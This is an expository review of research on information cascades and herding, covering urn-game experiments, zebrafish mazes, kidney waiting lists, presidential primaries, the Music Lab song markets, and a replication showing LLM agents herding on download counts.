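Each experiment compares its subjects with perfect reasoners, but a subject's best choice depends on how the real people before her behaved. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments to work out which choices would have earned the most. He grouped decisions made in the same experiment, after the same earlier choices and with the same signal. In each group, the share of cases in which the signal was wrong gives the average reward for going against it.

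A subject who understood her situation would contradict her own signal once it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average subject did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most subjects did not follow them.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker measured the rewards. Suppose an experimenter tells subjects that signals are right two-thirds of the time, but by bad luck only nine of 20 first movers get a correct signal. Weizsäcker's count would then wrongly imply that all 20 should have gone against their signals. The subjects could not have known about the bad luck, so following their signals was the right decision. In four of the experimental treatments, the count did imply that first movers should contradict their own signals.

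Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested Weizsäcker's counting method on simulated players who made random errors but otherwise judged their chances correctly. The more error-prone players seemed to need a 66 percent chance of being wrong before they usually abandoned their signals, although they had no such bias. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues therefore used the true signal quality subjects had been told, and estimated only how earlier people chose. Their data covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants and overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent.

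| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which half of subjects abandon it (ideal: 50%) | 68% | 61% |
| Best choice made when following others pays | 44% | 60% |

By the second measure, subjects still relied too much on their own signals but lost only modest earnings as a result. They earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their signals. These results also agree better with the same three researchers' large single experiment of nearly 20,000 decisions, in which the bias almost disappeared.

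Some of the remaining reliance on private signals may be deliberate. March and a colleague ran two sequences of participants side by side and let later participants see the choices from only one. When the reward for joining the herd was moderately weak, people whose choices others would see went against their own signals less often than people whose choices stayed hidden. Following your own signal when others can see your choice helps those who choose after you, so part of the apparent error in weighing evidence may be generosity.

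### Measuring the weight itself

A choice between two urns shows only which urn a person thinks is more likely, so Çelen and Kariv used a design that also shows how far her belief moved. Each subject has a signal drawn uniformly from the numbers between −10 and 10, and subjects predict whether the sum of all the signals is positive (A) or negative (B). Before seeing her own number, each subject states a cutoff, and she will choose A if her number is above it and B if it is below.

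The cutoff directly measures how much weight a subject gives to earlier choices. In theory, the first person sets it at 0. If she chooses A, her signal is 5 on average, so the second person should set his cutoff at −5. A second A moves the cutoff to −7.5, a third to −8.75, and each further A moves it half as far as the last. It never reaches −10, so a subject who sets it there has entered a cascade that a perfect reasoner would avoid.

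Order makes a large difference in this design, even with the same totals:

| Earlier choices | Correct cutoff for the next person | Chance that she chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, A, A | −8.1 | 91% |
| A, A, A, B | +0.6 | 47% |

Çelen and Kariv estimated a model of their subjects' behavior in which people allow for errors in earlier decisions, and so move their cutoffs less after each choice than the theory prescribes.

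De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, asked the second person in line for her belief after she saw the first person's action, and again after she saw her own signal. Asking twice let them measure separately the weight she gave to each. She gave her own signal the correct weight when it confirmed her first belief, but too much weight when it contradicted that belief.

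Bayes' rule can't produce this asymmetry. A person who doubts her predecessor should start with a weaker belief, but her own signal should then shift her log-odds by the same amount in either direction. De Filippis and colleagues suggest that people hold several views of their predecessor's rationality and settle on one only after seeing their own signal.

For example, suppose she thinks the first person either follows a signal that is right 70 percent of the time or chooses at random. If her own equally precise signal agrees with his choice, that combination has a probability of 29 percent if he follows his signal and 25 percent if he chooses at random, so the first explanation fits better. If her signal disagrees, the probabilities are 21 and 25 percent, so random choice fits better. She then ignores his choice and gives his option a 30 percent chance of being right, whereas a person who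 still believed he followed his signal would give it 50 percent. A second experiment supported this account.

It would also explain why subjects in the pooled data erred mostly when their signals opposed the crowd. But it concerns only the second person, so it doesn't show how weight changes further down the line. The study by Angrisani and colleagues followed longer lines and found that subjects discounted early and late predecessors by similar amounts.

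### Does it matter to observers that people spoke in turn?

Someone watching from outside the sequence has a slightly different problem, because she has to notice that the people in it could hear one another. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, describe experiments by Xie and Hayes in which participants watched informants draw balls from an urn with an 80:20 mix of colours. Some informants announced their conclusions in front of one another and others announced them privately. Participants trusted a unanimous group equally in both cases. When participants were asked to compare the two directly, about as many defended the public announcements as the private ones, and a quarter saw no difference.

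With signals this accurate, the mistake is small. Three private opinions would make the odds 64 to 1 that the group is right, while three public ones make them 16 to 1, still a 94 percent chance, if people with tied evidence follow their own balls. In earlier work by Whalen and colleagues, participants did become more sceptical when one of three informants dissented, or when all three had looked at the same ball.

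Richardson and colleagues suspected that experiments with coloured balls give people little reason to expect copying, so they told participants about an engineering team choosing between two model aeroplanes. They varied whether a dissenting member was very popular and whether that person spoke first or last. Participants understood that status and an emerging consensus could make people say things they did not privately believe, and they trusted a public consensus according to how well they thought it reflected the speakers' private opinions. So people can reason about speaking order when the story suggests a motive for copying, even if they don't do the arithmetic.

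Copying can also help when other people's choices add no information. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), members of groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn simultaneously in each of 20 rounds, with a new signal of 60 percent precision after each guess. Some groups saw everyone's signals, while others also saw everyone's past guesses, which a perfect reasoner would ignore. The groups that saw past guesses did better. Subjects relied on other people's guesses mainly when the signals were almost evenly split and the majority was hard to see, so those guesses served as a check on their own counting.

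When subjects' signals were private, seeing the others' guesses again improved their accuracy, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Everyone in these games moves at the same time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a first mover's choice deserves more weight than a last mover's.

### Zebrafish and the last one through

In *Follow the straggler*, Kadak and Miller (2020) used zebrafish in a Y-shaped maze to test Mann's prediction about following the last chooser. They trained one set of fish to take the left arm and another to take the right, using food and the company of other fish as rewards. They then released four trained fish about a second apart, followed by a fish that had never seen the maze. By choosing the order of the trained fish, they could show the untrained one sequences of choices that almost never occur in a free-swimming group.

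The trained fish often took the wrong arm, so Kadak and Miller sorted their 257 trials by what the naive fish saw. In 28 trials, the first three trained fish took one arm and the last took the other. Only five naive fish went with the majority, and 23 followed the last fish. When the four trained fish split evenly, the naive fish still showed strong preferences that depended on the order, which no rule based only on totals can explain.

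Kadak and Miller compared five models, each with one adjustable number:

| Model | What the fish responds to | Fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last choice | The last fish only | 234 |
| Mann's rational model | The full order | 247 |
| Order-aware estimation | The full order | 258 |
| Order-blind estimation | Totals | 322 |
| Quorum rule | Totals | 412 |

The simplest rule, in which a fish copies the last one about 83 percent of the time, fits the data better than Mann's model, in which a fish weighs the whole sequence. The 28 critical trials alone could not have settled this, because Mann's model, as fitted, predicts that 32 percent of fish will stay with the majority after such a sequence. At that rate, five or fewer out of 28 would do so about 8 percent of the time. The evidence against the model comes from all the sequences together.

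For lines of up to eight, copying the last fish always favours the same arm as Mann's model, so a fish loses little by using the shortcut. This agreement also makes it hard to tell why the fish copy the last one. The last fish was the nearest and had left only about a second earlier, so a naive fish may just have swum after it. Kadak and Miller note that a longer gap might change the result. Neither arm was better, and the naive fish had no information of their own, so the experiment can't show whether they would weigh the last choice correctly against private evidence.

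In a later study from the same laboratory, *Long-term environmental unpredictability increases social information use in zebrafish*, Sekulovski and Miller (2026) kept fish for three months in tanks that were either stable or constantly changing in temperature, feeding times and company. The fish then spent a week learning that one feeder held food, before watching others eat at the opposite one. Fish from the changing tanks were more likely than those from the stable tanks to go where they had just seen others feeding. This difference is in the right direction, because old evidence goes out of date faster in a changing environment. However, the study did not vary the order in which the other fish acted.

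### Why the urn is a poor test of order

In the standard urn game, an observer should not follow the last chooser against the majority. All signals are equally strong, so a person who breaks a run reveals only one contrary ball. At the rates in Koessler and colleagues' experiment, three choices of A followed by one of B leave the odds at 2.1 to 1 in favour of A, compared with 3.7 to 1 if the B comes first. The order changes how confident an observer should be, but she should side with the majority either way, so her choice alone will rarely show whether she noticed the difference.

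Çelen and Kariv's design has signals of every strength, so the order of earlier choices can reverse which choice is best. But the sequences that would test whether people account for order are rare. If everyone reasoned perfectly, only about one line in 24 would start with three matching choices followed by a contrary one. A human counterpart to the zebrafish experiment would have to show people such sequences often, keep the total for each option fixed, and record a cutoff or a stated belief after each sequence. The experimenter would also need to take the sequences from real lines and tell subjects how she picked them, because a dissenter she planted would give no evidence about the state.

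## Do early choices steer later ones in real settings and large populations?

In hospitals, elections and markets, researchers usually see people's choices but not their private signals. People who choose alike may have learned from one another, but they may also share information, tastes or incentives. Juanjuan Zhang's *The Sound of Silence* (2009) cites the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien re-analysed the data in 2001 and found that marketing had driven the spread, which researchers had previously attributed to doctors following their colleagues.

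Even when researchers know the order of choices, they can mistake hidden differences in quality for the influence of earlier choices. Suppose a seller offers each product to one buyer after another until someone takes it. Half of the products have a flaw that every buyer can see but the researcher can't. Buyers ignore one another's choices, and each takes a sound product with probability 10 percent and a flawed one with probability 2 percent. The first buyer accepts 6 percent of the time. Among products that 30 buyers have refused, 93 percent are flawed, so the next buyer accepts only 2.6 percent of the time, less than half the first buyer's rate.

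### Kidneys that other patients refused

Zhang studied the American waiting list for kidneys from dead donors. When a kidney becomes available, a national points system ranks the compatible patients in the area, and the kidney goes down the list until someone accepts it. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead of her has refused it. Privacy rules and the short time to decide leave patients little chance to talk to one another, and nobody gains by matching other patients' choices.

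Her data came from one large organ procurement organisation in Texas and covered 338 patients with blood type A, 275 kidneys and 9,384 decisions. Patients accepted 2.9 percent of offers, and on average the patient who accepted a kidney was 34th in the queue. The sample includes only kidneys that a patient eventually accepted. Hospitals discard more than a tenth of kidneys from dead donors after repeated refusals, so the data leave out some of the longest runs of refusals.

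In the raw data, about 10 percent of patients in first place in the queue accept the kidney, mostly because a perfect tissue match moves a patient to the top. Those in places 2 to 13 almost always refuse, and acceptance is higher further back. Patients near the front can expect another offer soon, so they can wait for a better kidney, and Zhang had to separate this effect from learning.

Zhang first looked at 58 donors who gave both kidneys. Each donor's two kidneys had the same recorded medical characteristics, but on average one was accepted at the 30th place in the queue and the other at the 45th. This gap is weak evidence of learning, though Zhang treats it as a first sign. She sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted sooner, so a gap was almost certain to appear. If each patient in a long queue had accepted with a fixed probability of 2.9 percent, regardless of what the others did,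 the average gap would have been about 34 places.

Zhang also estimated how acceptance varied with the number of earlier refusals, adjusting for the known characteristics of the patient and the kidney. Each refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 percent, so 30 refusals lowered them by about a third. But a flaw that patients could see and Zhang couldn't might produce the same pattern, as in the example of the seller.

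To test that explanation, she built a model of the whole decision. Each patient has a private signal about the kidney's hidden quality, such as her doctor's opinion. She also draws what she can from the earlier refusals, and compares accepting with waiting for a later offer. Zhang fitted this model and four rivals to the data:

- Hidden quality plays no part in decisions.
- Every patient knows the hidden quality, which is the shared-cause explanation.
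- Patients use their own signals and ignore earlier refusals.
- Patients know the signals of everyone ahead of them.

The model in which patients learn from refusals fitted best, and a statistical test clearly rejected the shared-cause version. The two models can be told apart because a flaw that everyone sees puts off the first patient as much as the thirtieth, whereas learning from refusals lowers patients' opinion of the kidney along the queue, at a speed that depends on who has refused it. The same patients also appeared at different places in the queue for different kidneys, which helped Zhang separate the effect of queue position from each patient's own habits.

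The result depends on the model's assumed form, including that signals are normally distributed. One puzzling estimate is that patients were more willing to accept a kidney that had spent longer in cold storage, although storage can damage it. Zhang suggests that patients reject obviously poor kidneys at once and take longer over borderline ones. If so, a delay gives information about quality, as slow choices did in Frydman and Krajbich's experiment, and later patients may have learned from it as well as from the refusals.

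### Which refusals carry weight

In the fitted model, the first refusal sharply lowers a kidney's perceived quality. About 11 percent of patients who are first in the queue have a perfect tissue match, compared with less than half a percent of all patients, and a patient who refuses a perfect match probably has a bad signal about the kidney. The next dozen or so refusals have little effect, because patients in those places refuse nearly everything. Refusals count for more further back, where patients are less choosy. They count for less again near the end of the queue, since more patients there refuse partly because of the earlier refusals.

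These weights come from the model, so they show how patients would respond if they reasoned as it assumes. The queue also can't show how people weigh a sequence that mixes acceptances and refusals. The first acceptance ends the sequence, so patients see only refusals, and anyone who knows how many there were also knows their order.

Zhang then simulated 10,000 kidneys to compare three kinds of information. She counted a decision as right if the patient would have made the same decision knowing the kidney's true quality.

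| What patients know besides their own signals | Right decision | Wrongly refuse | Wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier patients | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| That earlier patients refused | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Earlier patients' signals | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Learning from refusals makes patients turn down many more good kidneys, but it also helps them avoid most of the bad ones. On Zhang's measure of total benefit to patients, learning from refusals closes 63 percent of the gap between ignoring other patients and knowing the true quality, while sharing signals closes 99 percent. She therefore suggests letting patients pass on their reasons for refusing, if confidentiality rules permit. A patient who learned that the person ahead of her had a good signal but a poor tissue match might think better of the kidney after the refusal than before.

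### Surprises in the presidential primaries

American states hold their presidential primaries over several months, so later voters can see who won where and when. But voters in the same party also follow the same news and see similar advertising, so a candidate who wins early and then keeps winning may simply have been popular everywhere from the start.

Knight and Schiff (2010), in *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, used expectations to separate the influence of early results from a candidate's existing popularity. Voters should already expect a widely popular candidate to do well in the early states, so later voters learn nothing new when he does. In the paper's model, a candidate therefore gains momentum only by doing better than expected. Knight and Schiff fitted the model to daily polls from the 2004 campaign and found that John Kerry's surprising early wins took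 votes from Howard Dean. Early voters had up to five times as much influence on the choice of candidate as late voters, which helps explain where campaigns spent their advertising money.

Early voters can have this much influence without being better informed. Suppose ten equally large states vote one at a time, and an extra percentage point for a candidate in one state adds 0.4 points in each state that votes later. An extra point in the first state then adds a total of 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 points across the ten states, while an extra point in the last state adds only one.

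Comparing results with expectations removes the causes that people already knew about, but it can't rule out fresh news that changes opinion in early and late states together. Later voters may also follow a surprise winner to avoid wasting their votes, not just because his win tells them about his quality. For example, if three similar candidates are splitting the same group of voters, late voters can unite behind whichever did best early on. Deltas, Herrera and Polborn (2016) estimated a model with both motives from all the Democratic and Republican primaries between 2000 and 2012. They found that voting in sequence reduces vote splitting in the later states, but that voters may unite behind a weak candidate.

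By contrast, *Knockout blows or the status quo?* found little sign that primary results in 2016 moved support beyond existing trends. The study used more than 325,000 interviews to track daily changes in support. Josh Clinton, the political scientist behind it, concluded that early wins had not changed who won the nominations, according to Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019). One of the researchers told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that opinions did shift after primaries, but no more than on other days of the campaign.

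Both findings could be correct. An early result should matter less when voters already know the candidates well, and Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were famous long before 2016. The studies also used different methods, which could also explain the disagreement. The five-to-one figure describes the 2004 race and may not hold for other years.

### The same songs in parallel markets

An experiment can rule out shared causes by letting a crowd form several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in 2006 in a study called Music Lab. Participants could listen to any of 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they wanted. The researchers ran two experiments, each with nine separate markets for the same songs. In eight of them, people saw how many earlier participants in their own market had downloaded each song. In the ninth they saw no counts, so its downloads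 show how much each song appealed to people who chose independently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) later re-analysed the Music Lab data.

When people could see the download counts, success became more unequal and harder to predict. A song could become a hit in one market after an arbitrary early lead and do poorly in another. Differences in quality or advertising can't explain this, because the songs were the same everywhere. The effect was stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which showed the counts but arranged the songs randomly in a grid.

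Hashemi and colleagues used the data to test whether the first 30 participants' choices or the songs' independent appeal better predicted later success. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Correlation between songs' shares of downloads | Songs in random positions | Songs listed by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 participants and everyone after them | 0.32 | 0.72 |
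| Market without counts and markets with counts | 0.74 | 0.56 |

When songs appeared in random positions, their independent appeal predicted later choices much better than early choices did. Early choices were the better predictor only when they also determined which songs appeared at the top of the list. Position alone explains part of that change, since people tended to pick songs near the top even when the order was random. The early figures are also noisy because 30 people make few downloads relative to 48 songs, so 0.32 probably understates the link between early and later choices.

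Participants saw only running totals, so the experiment can't show whether people would weigh choices differently if they knew the order. The first participants had more influence because everyone after them saw totals that included their downloads.

It also doesn't show that people treated the counts as evidence of quality. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and every newcomer picks one with probability proportional to its download count. Although nobody learns anything about the songs, a song's long-run share of downloads is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, and its share differs by 33 percentage points on average between two such markets.

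### Do the mistakes correct themselves?

Music Lab's crowds partly recovered from their early mistakes, unlike the crowds in the basic cascade model. Van de Rijt showed this in 2022 by splitting each market's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the songs' popularity in the market where listeners couldn't see download counts. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the calculation.

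| Correlation with independent popularity | Songs in random positions | Songs listed by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier half of downloads | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Later half of downloads | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Markets in which it rose | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The later figures count only new downloads, so they show that people's choices were changing, not just that early accidents mattered less in a larger total. The recovery was smaller when songs appeared in order of popularity, probably because fewer people reached the good songs further down.

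A likely reason for the recovery is that participants listened to a song before deciding whether to download it. A high count could persuade someone to try a dull song, but after hearing it she would have less reason to defer to the crowd and could still decline to download it.

Other researchers have created the early advantage themselves. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which a single arbitrary positive rating set off herding, and a 2014 study by van de Rijt and others in which small arbitrary advantages led to further success in several social settings. Both studies assigned the advantage without regard to quality, so quality can't explain the success that followed. Macy and colleagues studied parallel groups of Democrats and Republicans taking positions on policy issues. They found in 2019 that, depending on early choices, the party that supported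 a position in one group could oppose it in another.

Employers may learn from other employers' refusals, much as kidney patients learn from other patients' refusals of a kidney. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which firms were less interested in applicants who had been unemployed for longer, apparently because they inferred that other employers had rejected them. But firms can't tell from a gap in a CV how many employers rejected the applicant, or in what order, so they have to guess how much evidence the gap provides.

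### Thirteen language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 large language models. They ran 168,480 agents, each a copy of one model with its own age, sex, country and musical tastes. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one market without counts and 16 with counts, eight of which listed songs by popularity. When titles appeared in random order, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's downloads had, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. When popular songs came first, they moved about four times as far. Models that reason step by step before answering moved much less than the others. With popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than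 independent appeal did for all 13 models. For reasoning models, later choices had an average correlation of 0.88 with early choices and 0.69 with independent appeal. For the other models, the averages were 0.93 and 0.34. Unlike the human crowds, the models' crowds did not consistently recover.

The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard real recordings, chose how many to try and decided what to download for themselves, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the gap comes from these differences. Each market also contained copies of a single model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, so newer models may herd less than these 13 did. Like the people in Music Lab, the agents saw totals and, in half of the markets, a ranking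 based on them, but never the order of earlier recommendations.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, also gave their agents only totals. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The proportion was the same in both cases, so the agents' decisions depended heavily on the number of people behind it. But the agents were told to maximise engagement, so they might have shared a popular post without treating its popularity as evidence that it was right.
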